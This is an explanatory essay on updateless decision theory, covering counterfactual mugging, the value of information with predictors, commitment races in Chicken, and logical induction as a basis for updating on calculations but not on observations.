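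Meeting these conditions can also save a lot of computation. Ten flips can produce 1,024 sequences, so a policy for version A has to include 1,024 answers to Omega's request, and there are 2^1,024 such policies. An agent that conditions on the flips it saw only has to compare paying with refusing. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible for a powerful agent to choose a whole policy in one big computation, so the savings are a practical reason to update where updating does no harm.

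When the conditions fail, a partially updateless agent ignores how its choice affects other cells. This is a mistake in version B, but it is the purpose of the partition in Lizard World. The definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both a payoff in one cell depends on a response in another. To tell them apart, the designer needs a reason to care about what Omega would have done after a different demonstration, but not about what the lizards would have done.

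An agent also may not want to divide information as sharply as a partition does. In a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski doubted that everything falls neatly into information to ignore and information to update on, and preferred to ask how the agent wants its action to depend on what it learns. The definition partly accommodates this, because a policy can respond to an observation that the agent has not conditioned on. But it doesn't cover an agent that keeps the tails branch in its calculations and cares less about it. If such an agent weighted utility after tails by w and utility after heads by one, it would pay in the ordinary mugging whenever w was above 0.1.

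### Conditioning on what the agent would do

Step 3 of the definition assumes that the agent's prior includes probabilities for its own policies. Scott Garrabrant considered an EDT agent whose prior lacks these probabilities and covers only its observations, its actions and the resulting utility. To be updateless, this agent has to condition on "I would do a if I saw o" without conditioning on o. It is unclear what this means, because ordinary conditioning applies to events, and that conditional is not an event.

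An obvious substitute is the event "either I do not see o, or I do a". Conditioning on it rules out the worlds in which the agent sees o and does something else. Garrabrant's example has two possible observations and two possible actions, and each of the four combinations has probability ¼. Ruling out one combination leaves the other three with probability ⅓ each, so the probability of o falls from ½ to ⅓, even though the agent was only considering how to respond to o.

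This could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a fire alarm will ring, and a 99% chance that it will leave the building if the alarm rings. Leaving has a utility of -1, staying in a fire has a utility of -50, and the utility is 0 if there is no alarm. Conditional on "either there is no alarm, or I stay", the probability of an alarm drops to about 0.1%, because this condition rules out nearly all the worlds with an alarm. Staying then has an expected utility of about -0.06, compared with -0.10 for leaving. The agent decides to stay because staying looks like evidence that the alarm will not ring.

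Garrabrant's solution keeps the probability of o fixed and moves all of it to the worlds where the agent sees o and does a. In the four-combination example, seeing o and doing a then has probability ½, while the two combinations without o keep their ¼ each. In the fire alarm example, the expected loss is 5 for staying and 0.1 for leaving, so the agent leaves.

Formally, Q is the distribution closest to the prior P among those in which the agent does a with probability x given o, in the limit as x approaches one. Garrabrant measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Averaging by P gives the solution that leaves the probability of o unchanged, while averaging by Q and requiring the agent to do a for certain gives ⅓ again.

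Keeping the probability of o fixed causes a different problem. The agent then believes that its choices can never affect what it observes, which is false in the transparent Newcomb problem, where its response to a full box helps determine whether the box will be full. The problem also affects the ordinary mugging, where changing the agent's response to heads doesn't change any of its probabilities given tails, so the agent sees no connection between paying and receiving the $100.

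One repair is to count Omega's simulation of the agent as another instance of the agent and to condition on how every instance responds. The simulated agent's response to heads would then match the real agent's. Garrabrant found this unsatisfactory because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. A partially updateless agent has the same difficulty in any cell that contains more than one observation, unless its prior describes how its policy affects the rest of the world.

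### Which counterparts to coordinate with

None of this determines which evidence partition the agent should use. Vladimir Nesov suggested starting from the versions of the agent that need to coordinate. In counterfactual mugging, these are the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails. Each sets aside whatever the other does not know. They then have the same information and reason in the same way, so they arrive at the same strategy. Each uses what it set aside to find its own part in that strategy. The two agents need to set aside only the result of the toss, because they share all their other information.

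Nesov contrasted this with making a commitment in the past. An agent that asks what it would have committed to has to reason from an earlier state of knowledge, which leaves out many other things it has since learned. Under Nesov's suggestion, it needs only the knowledge that the coordinating versions share now, even if they never had a common past in which they knew only that.

The suggestion gives sensible answers in the cases above. In version A of the mugging with evidence, the relevant counterpart saw the same demonstration but saw tails on the official flip, so the agent may update on the demonstration. In version B, the counterparts include agents that saw each of the other possible demonstrations, so the agent should set the demonstration aside too. On Earth, the version that sees heads and the version that sees tails both know that there are no lizards around them, and can safely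 use that fact. But these answers depend on first deciding who the counterparts are. If the agent also tries to coordinate with its counterpart in Lizard World, it has to set aside the knowledge that it is on Earth, and it will refuse Omega.

A case from Wei Dai, in which the millionth digit of pi determines who controls the universe, poses a problem for Nesov's suggestion. An agent that wants paperclips has won control, and it can either make 10^10 paperclips or give control to a rival that wants staples. Had the digit been different, the rival would have had control, and 10^20 paperclips would have been made if it had given that control up. Both sides know the digit, so under Nesov's suggestion they use it, and the winner keeps control. But before calculating the digit, the agent would have wanted to turn itself into one that gives up control, since that offered an even chance of ten billion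 times as many paperclips. Nesov first defended keeping control, then changed position more than once and ended up unsure which decision was right.

Nesov later suggested viewing an updateless agent as a coalition. A version of the agent that knows little chooses a plan for all the better-informed versions it could become, and they follow the plan as long as they belong to the coalition. Nesov had in mind agents that learn their goals from the world, so versions in different worlds may want different things and the plan has to be a bargain among them. A better-informed version can leave the coalition by no longer listening to the one that knows less, and Nesov proposed this as a natural way to limit how updateless an agent is.

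In this way, an agent on Earth could leave a coalition that sacrifices its interests to those of its counterpart in Lizard World. But an agent that sees heads can also save $10 by leaving its coalition with the agent that sees tails, and if Omega foresees this, the agent that sees tails gets nothing. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to leave. If it left whenever staying looked like a loss, it would refuse to pay Omega, just as an updateful agent does.

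## Why can't the agent learn everything and then choose what to use?

An agent could try to learn all it can, look at its situation, and only then decide which facts to use and which to set aside. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this doesn't work, because there is a trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can fit the action to the fact, but anyone who can predict how the action depends on it may be able to exploit the agent.

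### Why free information usually helps

The ordinary $45 bet on a fair coin, which loses $10 on heads and wins $100 on tails, shows the benefit of learning. An agent that has to decide without seeing the coin accepts the bet. If it can look first, it accepts after tails and declines after heads, which is worth

½ × $0 + ½ × $100 = $50

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility in a standard decision problem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the argument and its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an experiment costs nothing and has several possible results e. Then

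max over a of Σ P(e) × E( u | a, e ) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over a of E( u | a, e )

The left side is the value of choosing one action without knowing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing after seeing it. An agent that sees the result can pick a different action for each one. It can also pick the same action every time, so it cannot do worse on average, and it does better unless one action is best for every result.

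Good wanted to justify the principle that people should use all the evidence they have. Good's theorem seems to cover only gathering new evidence, but he replied that consulting what one already knows is also an observation, like looking something up in a record. If that is right, the theorem is also an argument against setting evidence aside.

### What a predictor changes

Leonard Savage, who had proved a version of the theorem in 1954, thought it almost obvious, because a person is "free to ignore the observation". Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes this remark and shows where the reasoning fails. Counterfactual mugging is already an exception:

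| | Value if the agent decides without using the result of the toss | Value if the agent updates on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | $45 | $50 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $45 | $0 |

Good's proof finds the best action for each result separately, so it does not cover the mugging, where the payoff after tails depends on how the agent would have responded to heads.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the proof's assumptions. The agent must be certain that it will condition on the result and then choose the best action, and making the observation must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

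When others predict the agent, the assumption that fails is independence between the agent's choices and the state of the world. The state now includes what other people do, and they respond to what they expect the agent to do with its information. Wheeler gives an example from the economist Martin Osborne that needs no supernatural predictor. It can be told with two people, Ann and Ben, who choose at the same time:

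- Ann can take $2, or open one of two doors. One door hides $3 and the other hides nothing.
- Ben can trust Ann or play safe. If he trusts her, he gets $2 if she takes the $2 and nothing if she opens a door. If he plays safe, he gets $1 whatever she does, and Ann's winnings shrink to a tenth.

If neither of them knows where the $3 is, opening a door is worth $1.50 to Ann on average, so she takes the $2. Ben can predict this, so he trusts her, and both get $2. Now suppose Ann knows which door hides the money, and Ben knows that she knows. Opening that door is better for her whatever Ben does, so Ben plays safe, and Ann ends up with 30 cents. She would promise to ignore what she knows, but if Ben believed her, she would do better to break the promise, so he has no reason to believe it. Being able to ignore the information therefore helps her only if Ben expects her to ignore it.

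Some agents would foresee such a loss and refuse to look. Skyrms considers an EDT agent that is offered a free look inside the closed box before it chooses in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is just as accurate for people who get this offer. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking is a strong sign that the closed box is empty. With a near-perfect predictor, the agent expects about $1 million if it doesn't look and about $1,000 if it does, so it declines. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* analyses the same case and finds that EDT violates the condition that the probability of the box being empty should not depend on whether the agent looks.

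### The regress

Soto argues that if the agent learns everything and has a separate rule for selecting which facts to use, the same problem arises for the rule, because we still have to decide what it may depend on.

Suppose the rule takes every fact into account, including that the coin landed heads. The agent keeps its $10 if it uses the result of the toss, but pays $10 and gets nothing back if it ignores the result. The rule therefore selects the result, and the agent refuses to pay. Omega predicts the agent's final decision, however the agent reaches it, and so would have paid nothing after tails. The agent misses out on the $45 bet, just like an agent with no selection rule.

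Now suppose the rule isn't allowed to take the result into account. It then gives the same answer after heads as after tails, and the agent could have worked out that answer before the toss. Under the prior, ignoring the result is worth $45, so the agent pays. The designer wanted this outcome, but the agent did not learn everything and then choose what to use. It made that choice using its prior, so it is updateless about which facts to use, even if it goes on to update on many of them.

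As a compromise, the rule could use some facts to decide which others to use. For example, it might have the agent ignore the coin if the agent is on Earth, which gives the right answer in the Lizard World example. But something must determine that the rule may depend on being on Earth and not on the coin. If a further rule determines this, the same question arises about what that rule may depend on. The series of rules ends either in one that uses everything or in one that the prior has fixed.

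A commenter on Soto's post thought it should be possible to design software that no information could harm. Soto called the suggested designs sandboxes, closed-off parts of the agent that handle a fact without passing it on, and thought they ran into the same regress. If a sandbox releases the result of the toss after tails but withholds it after heads, the agent can infer heads from the missing result, just as Bob inferred that Alice's hidden card was high. If the sandbox withholds the result in both cases, the agent can't infer it, but then the designer has decided in advance that the agent won't update on it.

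The regress still allows some kinds of selection, because a rule can safely depend on any fact that nobody else's behaviour is tied to. In version A of the mugging with evidence, for instance, the agent lost nothing by using the demonstration flips. The argument shows only that the agent must decide whether to use a fact without relying on that fact. This restriction would be mild if the agent could tell which facts were dangerous to use.

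### When the agent knows what lies ahead

Selection works in an easy case that Soto imagines. An agent is uncertain whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, and might face a mugging that uses this digit as its coin. The agent is confident that it will otherwise need the digit only when a television quiz host asks for it. It can commit to calculating the digit during the quiz, answering, and then forgetting it.

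Suppose the host pays $20 for a correct answer. The mugging has its usual stakes, with an odd digit in place of heads. If odd and even are equally likely under the prior, and the agent will face both situations, the possible policies have these values:

| When the agent uses the digit | Quiz | Mugging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both situations | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| In neither | $10 | $45 | $55 |
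| Only in the quiz | $20 | $45 | $65 |

The agent doesn't have to forget the digit if it can stick to a policy of answering the host correctly and paying Omega. But it could write this policy only because it had a complete list of the situations where the digit would matter.

Suppose the agent must decide in advance whether to use the digit in one more situation, which will resemble the quiz with probability q and the mugging with probability 1 − q. Using the digit is worth $20 × q, and ignoring it is worth $10 × q + $45 × (1 − q), so the agent should use the digit only if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. An agent that puts q at 90% and one that puts it at 70% will adopt opposite rules, though neither has made a mistake. More evidence about q might lead them to agree, but they would first have to decide whether to use that evidence.

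The agent can sometimes wait until it sees the situation and then decide without using the digit. This works if the situation is clearly labelled, as when Omega explains the rules. It is much harder if the agent cannot tell whether somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done had the digit been different.

A real agent faces this choice about every fact it might learn. Soto thinks the agent may discover useful patterns, such as whole areas of thought that are usually safe to explore. Soto also mentions unpublished work by Diffractor on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume that the world contains few "information traps", which are facts that an agent would be worse off for learning.

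### Chicken and commitment races

Counterfactual mugging is a strange game that almost nobody expects to play. Soto argues that the trade-off matters anyway, because situations with the same structure are common when agents with conflicting goals deal with each other. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. In this table, your payoff comes first:

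| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| You go straight | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Swerving is humiliating, but a crash is far worse. If you watch the other driver and respond as well as you can, you will swerve whenever they go straight. This protects you from a crash, but a driver who knows you play this way will go straight and win. You would have done better by visibly throwing your steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver would then have had to swerve.

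*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides reason like this, choosing only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignoring how the situation arose. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. If both do so, they can make incompatible commitments that leave both worse off.

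This can happen even if neither agent is reckless. Suppose you think there is a probability r that the other driver is a watcher, who will see your commitment and swerve. Otherwise, they have already committed to going straight. Suppose also that two watchers would both swerve. Committing is then worth 10r − 100(1 − r) and watching is worth −10(1 − r), so committing is better if r is above 0.9. If two drivers are each 95% sure that the other is a watcher, each expects to gain 4.5 by committing and to lose 0.5 by watching. Both commit, and each loses 100. Each followed the policy that looked best under their prior, as an updateless agent would.

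Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that modify themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, but they can give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war.

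Which agent commits "first" in such a race depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on which acts earlier by the clock. An agent can therefore lose its advantage just by thinking about its opponent. Suppose you work out how the other driver reasons and conclude that they will go straight. You now have the same information as if you had seen them throw out their steering wheel, and if you respond to it, you will swerve. If they can predict that you will think this through, they have a reason to go straight. If you had committed before considering them at all, they would have had to adapt to you.

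Even a rough guess about the other side's incentives can have this effect, so the agent has a reason to stop thinking early. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". One response is to let agents update on all their own calculations, so they never have a reason to avoid thinking.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it. In a game of Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold, and if both drivers do, neither gains anything by throwing out the steering wheel. This defence works in an actual car, but it is harder to use against an opponent who can work out what you will do without any signal from you, although the commenter thought that an agent could also refuse to simulate its opponent.

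Kokotajlo acknowledges that agents also have a reason to wait, because they want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but worries that the race makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, while they still understand little. After first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the commitment binding.

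### Is information ever dangerous to a rational agent?

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's post that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, unless somebody might punish it for having learned something. He thought that anyone who did so would have to make themselves worse off. An updateless agent can accept an offer to look inside Newcomb's closed box, because its policy can be to take only that box whatever it sees. In Chicken, it can watch the other driver throw out the steering wheel and still go straight, if that is its policy. Information harms the EDT agent because that agent has to act on what it learns.

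Soto accepted this, but replied that no rule for which information an action should depend on suits every set of beliefs. The agent has to decide using its prior, before it can find out whether the decision was good, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. A completely updateless agent would be safe from all harmful information, but it would be stuck with any mistakes in its prior, including any kind of opponent the prior left out.

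Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to resist commitments without avoiding information about them. Two players can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and one of them insists on $6. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the other player, who regards $5 as fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player who insists then expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by insisting. In the Chicken game above, a driver who sees the other commit could go straight with a probability just above 1/11, which makes the commitment worth slightly less than zero to the other driver.

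If the method fails to deter the other driver from committing, it loses about 18 on average, compared with 10 for swerving. Soto also pointed out that the other player can use the same method with a different idea of fairness. Someone who thinks $6 is their fair share may punish you for holding out for $5, hoping you will adopt their standard. Whether to hold out or give way depends on which kind of opponent you think is more likely, which is again a matter of the agents' priors.

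Yudkowsky doubts that very capable agents would play this way, and expects them to find policies that give nobody a reason to try to outmanoeuvre them. Soto thought it less likely than not that most of them would converge on the same degree of updatelessness. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of oneself than against a human, and greater intelligence makes it easier to beat only the human. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009 without much progress, was unsure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal described properties a solution should have, and agreed that it left a basic structural problem unresolved. Kokotajlo expects capable agents to handle commitment races better than people do, but worries that they might bind themselves early, before they are capable enough to see the danger.

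## Can the agent update on calculations but not on observations?

Commitment races arise because an agent can weaken its position just by thinking. One way to avoid them is to let the agent update on everything it works out by reasoning but not on anything it observes. A commenter on Soto's post called this the natural choice of what to update on.

The rule depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) illustrates it with a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. If the output depends on a coin toss that we missed, our uncertainty is empirical, and thinking won't remove it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, our uncertainty is logical, and we can remove it by doing the calculation ourselves, without observing anything new.

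An agent that follows the rule calculates for as long as it finds useful and uses the results to estimate how well each policy would do. It then adopts the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and takes the action that policy prescribes for its observations. In the ordinary counterfactual mugging, the agent cannot calculate how the coin fell, so it still assigns tails a probability of one half, and it pays.

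### Why draw the line there?

The commenter gave two reasons. The first is that the rule never discourages clear thinking. An agent that updates on its calculations can drop an early plan as soon as it finds a mistake in it, while an agent that is updateless about its own reasoning has to follow whatever policy looked best before it had thought much. If two drivers who update on their calculations play Chicken, neither is stuck with a decision to go straight that it made after a few seconds' thought.

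The second reason is that the agent still does well in common cases where others predict it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it takes only the second box even after seeing the million there, because it does not update on what it sees. In the card game, it hides a low card from Bob.

The rule also fits the mathematics of probability. In logic, a true statement follows from any statement, so if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from "1 + 1 = 2". A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a gap in probability theory, but it also supports the rule. The prior of an ideal updateless agent settles every question that calculation could answer and leaves open only what the agent will observe. When a real agent calculates, it finds out what its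 prior would have been if it could have thought everything through.

Both reasons have an exception, called Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is simple enough for the agent to run the same calculation. If the agent works out that the predictor has filled the closed box, it takes this as given, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than taking only the closed one. A predictor that foresees this will leave the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. The agent would have been richer if it had not done the calculation, so following the rule can leave an agent worse off for thinking. A capable agent might often deal with predictors whose reasoning it could reproduce.

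The rule doesn't help with Lizard World either. An agent on Earth knows by observation that there are no lizards around it, but the rule doesn't let it update on that observation. It therefore still gives Lizard World its prior probability, and may refuse Omega as a result.

### The mugging with a digit of pi

The obvious test is the mugging that uses the trillionth digit of pi as its coin, with an odd digit counting as heads. Omega could show that it hasn't picked a digit that suits it by asking the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then using the digit of pi in that position.

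Before calculating the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying if the digit is odd is worth $45. When it calculates that the digit is odd, it updates on this result, gives "even" a probability of zero, and keeps its $10. The table shows three agents' expected payoffs before the toss or the calculation, if Omega correctly predicts what each would do after calculating that the digit was odd.

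| What the agent updates on | Mugging with a coin | Mugging with a digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and calculations | $0 | $0 |
| Calculations only | $45 | $0 |
| Neither | $45 | $45 |

Whether the agent in the second row loses anything real may depend on whether we consider one digit or many. Suppose a thousand people each meet an Omega with a different digit. About half the digits are odd, so if everyone would pay after an odd digit, about 500 people lose $10 and about 500 gain $100, for a total gain of $45,000. If everyone would refuse, they get nothing. In the discussion of Dai's paperclip case, one participant argued for cooperating on these grounds. Nesov replied that this replaces the original problem with one in which the agent decides for many digits at once. When there is only one digit, an agent that knows it is odd has nothing to gain by paying, because an odd digit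 could never have been even.

The commenter on Soto's post accepted that the agent would do badly in a world with many such muggings, but saw no reason to expect them to be common. The agent could also protect itself if it heard about the game before calculating the digit, by binding itself to pay or building another agent that would. EDT agents could do the same in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems.

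This remedy requires the agent to decide what to commit to before it has thought much, as Soto pointed out, so it may commit to something foolish. An agent that gains by binding itself before it calculates also has a reason to hurry, which is how commitment races begin. The rule only removes the commitments that a fully updateless agent treats as already made. The commenter didn't offer the remedy as a complete solution, and preferred losing some value to facing the complications of being updateless about logic. The drawback is that the agent does not tile, because before calculating the digit it would rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

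### Is the line sharp?

Soto's first objection drew on *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, in which the philosopher W. V. Quine denied that we can sharply separate statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on how the world is. Quine held that our beliefs form a web, and that experience bears on all of it, including logic and mathematics. If so, there may be no clear division between what an agent calculates and what it observes.

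The commenter replied that a designer can draw the line without settling this question. The agent has a prior over possible universes and receives observations through a channel. It updates on its internal calculations but not on what comes through the channel. Another commenter drew the line by the kind of fact involved. An empirical question has several consistent answers, so even an agent with unlimited computing power would need observations to settle it. A logical question has only one consistent answer, and the agent is unsure of it only because its computing power is limited.

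These two definitions differ when an agent reads a digit of pi off a pocket calculator. The digit is a logical fact, but the agent learned it by observation. Under the first definition, the agent doesn't update on the display, so it pays Omega even after reading that the digit is odd. If it then checks the result in its head, it refuses. Under the second definition, it refuses as soon as it trusts the display. Both definitions are precise enough to build into an agent, but each has a problem. Under the first, the decision depends on where the calculation took place, which seems irrelevant to whether the agent should pay. Under the second, the agent has to use empirical evidence to decide how far to trust the calculator.

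Soto thought the philosophical problem might not matter in practice, and was willing to assume that all highly capable agents would classify information the same way. The commenter doubted that this was necessary, since the agents could discuss borderline cases with each other.

### Can rivals exploit an agent that keeps to it?

Soto was more worried that other agents would break the rule by not updating on calculations. If Soto were sure that everyone else would give up the advantages of being updateless about logic, Soto would too. But a driver in Chicken can profit from opponents who respond to whatever they calculate, so the temptation to break the rule grows as more agents adopt it.

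Soto described this as a problem of equilibrium selection. There are several stable ways for a group of agents to behave, and the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Soto did not think it very likely that they would all settle on never exploiting each other's reasoning, because they may start with different priors and commit before their beliefs converge. Saying that they should all use the correct decision theory doesn't help, since they may disagree about which one is correct.

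The commenter asked for an example of bargaining in which an agent needs to be updateless about logic, and thought Chicken showed the opposite, because agents that ignore their own reasoning crash. Soto didn't have time to answer in detail. In Chicken, the rule exposes an agent to repeated small losses against committed drivers but protects it from a crash.

Which matters more depends on how often each happens. Soto compared updateful agents to gamblers who stake only part of their wealth on each bet and tend to survive longer than those who maximise expected wealth. But Soto noted that an agent may lose most of its resources if others keep exploiting it, and left open which kind of agent would do better in the long run.

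### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent could instead be updateless about logic as well. It would treat the digit of pi the same way as the coin, and would pay even after calculating that the digit was odd. To do this, it needs a prior that gives "the digit is odd" a probability of one half, which is not allowed in standard probability theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction allows an agent to update on calculations but not on observations. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price of its share. A slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another, while traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, using strategies that a computer can carry out fairly quickly (in polynomial time). The agent is a logical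 inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This forces the agent to learn patterns before it can prove them. Suppose it priced "the nth digit of pi is odd" at 30 cents for every n. A trader could buy one share of each, and about half would turn out to be worth $1. The trader would make an average of 20 cents per share, with no limit on the total. A logical inductor must therefore eventually price these claims near 50 cents for distant digits, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it will eventually give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7.

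Logical induction weakens a traditional test of rationality. Under that test, your probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can offer you bets that you will accept and that are certain to lose you money. Demski and colleagues point out that the test assumes the bookmaker knows no more than you do. A bookmaker who has finished a calculation you have only begun can take your money even if you reasoned well. Logical induction requires only that the agent is not easy to exploit.

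The method also applies to other agents' decisions. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the sentence may be "the opponent will cooperate", so an agent can adjust its confidence in that sentence while still looking for a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, it does not select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

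### Why early beliefs are a poor prior

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it relies on the beliefs it had at the start. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can change a logical inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days and it will still be a logical inductor. This is because a trader can make only a limited profit on those days, and the definition rules out only unlimited profits. So a logical inductor could be certain of two contradictory claims on its first day.

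Suppose the agent's early probability that Omega's digit is odd happens to be 0.99. A policy of paying when the digit is odd is then worth −$8.90, so the agent refuses. After more thought, it might lower this probability to one half, which would make the policy worth $45. But an agent that is updateless about logic still refuses, because it uses its first estimate. Its early beliefs about Omega's honesty or about arithmetic may be just as bad. A broad prior gives Lizard World some probability because the agent has not yet made any observations, but an early inductor can give any absurd possibility a high probability for no reason.

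Running the inductor longer before fixing the prior would improve its beliefs, but would also let it learn more of the digits that Omega might use. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* explores a compromise in which an inductor that has run for a short time chooses how to use the results of one that runs longer.

Demski and colleagues hope for an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever this does no harm, so that its bad early beliefs matter less. As with empirical uncertainty, the agent could act this way when its response to one observation affects neither the probabilities of the observations nor the payoffs after the others. Its bad estimates for the other observations would then do no damage. But it is much less clear what the possible observations are when an agent is sitting still and thinking than when it is observing an ordinary coin.

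### What does an agent observe when it thinks?

Demski and colleagues count the agent's entire list of beliefs as its observation, not just the theorems it has proved. Two agents that have proved the same theorems can still have different beliefs about a distant digit, because one has tried more ways of estimating it. A policy then assigns an action to each list of beliefs the agent might have.

This makes the observations too large for the agent to think about. To calculate the expected utility of a policy, the agent needs a probability for each list of beliefs it might come to hold. On any day, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all those prices has to mention every priced sentence, so it is far longer than any of them and has no price itself. The lists for later days are longer still. The agent therefore has no probability for ending up in any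 of the situations its policy covers.

In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat proposed a repair called Bayesian Logical Induction. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability. On each day, Eisenstat distinguishes small sentences, which the market has priced, from large ones, which it has not. Anyone can assign prices to the large sentences without breaking the definition of a logical inductor, as long as the number of small sentences grows fast enough. Eisenstat uses this freedom to give the agent beliefs about its own future beliefs. Prices are rounded, so that there are only finitely many possible price lists for each day, and they must satisfy four conditions:

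1. Small sentences keep their original prices, apart from the rounding.
2. If the agent supposes that a particular list will be its price list on some later day, it gives each sentence the price on that list.
3. If it supposes particular lists for two later days, it uses the list for the later one.
4. Today's price for a sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

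For example, suppose the agent gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.5 today, and thinks that further calculation will change this to either 0.8 or 0.4. The fourth condition requires the agent to give the first outcome a probability of ¼ and the second ¾, because ¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.5. The same weights must give today's probability for every other sentence on the two lists.

Tomorrow, the agent sees which price list it has and conditions on that fact. By the second condition, the resulting prices are exactly those on the list. Each day's thinking thus becomes ordinary conditioning on an observation, so there is a specific fact that an updateless agent can decline to update on.

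The four conditions also allow a useless solution. The agent could be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which makes the average correct for every sentence. But whenever it learned anything, it would observe an event to which it had assigned probability zero, and conditioning on such an event is undefined. This certainty would probably also conflict with its small beliefs, since a logical inductor learns that its prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's conditions are important but incomplete.

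An updateless agent also has to judge large sentences such as "if my beliefs were exactly these, I would pay", and to connect them with what it knows about muggings in general. Soto proposed that an agent which believes a general claim should believe every instance of it to the same extent, however large the instance is. An agent that believes Omega rewards a willingness to pay in any state of mind would then believe this of each particular state. Demski and colleagues would also require the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some version of these conditions will make UDT 1.0 work for an agent with logical uncertainty.

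### What the 2023 work achieved

Some of these ideas come from a project that Soto and Demski began in the summer of 2023. It led to a technical report with Alex Appel, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which is listed in *Martín Soto CV*. The report uses logical inductors to build learning about logic into the decision theory itself, whereas functional decision theory has to start from fixed beliefs about how calculations affect one another.

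They found extra rationality conditions strong enough to define a version of UDT for logical inductors. But Demski and colleagues later wrote that this version was not very good, and that the project did not produce a theorem showing that such an agent tiles. Soto thought the work had made the trade-off between learning and strategy look even more fundamental. The only choice their framework left to the designer was what the agent should update on.

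The question is still open. *Coherent Care* says that one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should include. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper on tiling as an incremental improvement. Its main advance is to assume that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, whereas the earlier paper covered only deliberate self-modification whose effects were certain.

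### What if the digit had been different?

All this work assumes that it makes sense to ask what an agent would have done if a digit of pi had been different. In the mugging with a coin, Omega can imagine the coin landing tails without changing anything else, but a different digit of pi would contradict the rest of mathematics.

Demski once hoped to use such impossible suppositions. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes that the agent can use a hypothetical set of axioms to prove how well it would have done with a different strategy. The agent would trust these proofs at least as much as its own intuition. This might substitute for updatelessness, but only if somebody first explains which axioms to use.

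Another approach used universal inductors, which have a full probability distribution at every stage and are given no theorems. According to *Universal Inductors*, they can imitate an agent that has learned some theorems by conditioning on them. This looked promising for updatelessness because an agent that learns by conditioning could also choose not to condition. But *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes a design that conflated uncertainty about which logical theory was true with uncertainty about what a particular calculation would produce. The agent was updateless only about the first.

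*Doubts about Updatelessness* explains why uncertainty about calculations is so hard to preserve. A universal inductor that has run for long enough and seen enough binary digits of pi will predict the later digits correctly without being shown them, because it can find the pattern they follow. Withholding a digit from such an agent therefore does not keep the digit's probability at one half.

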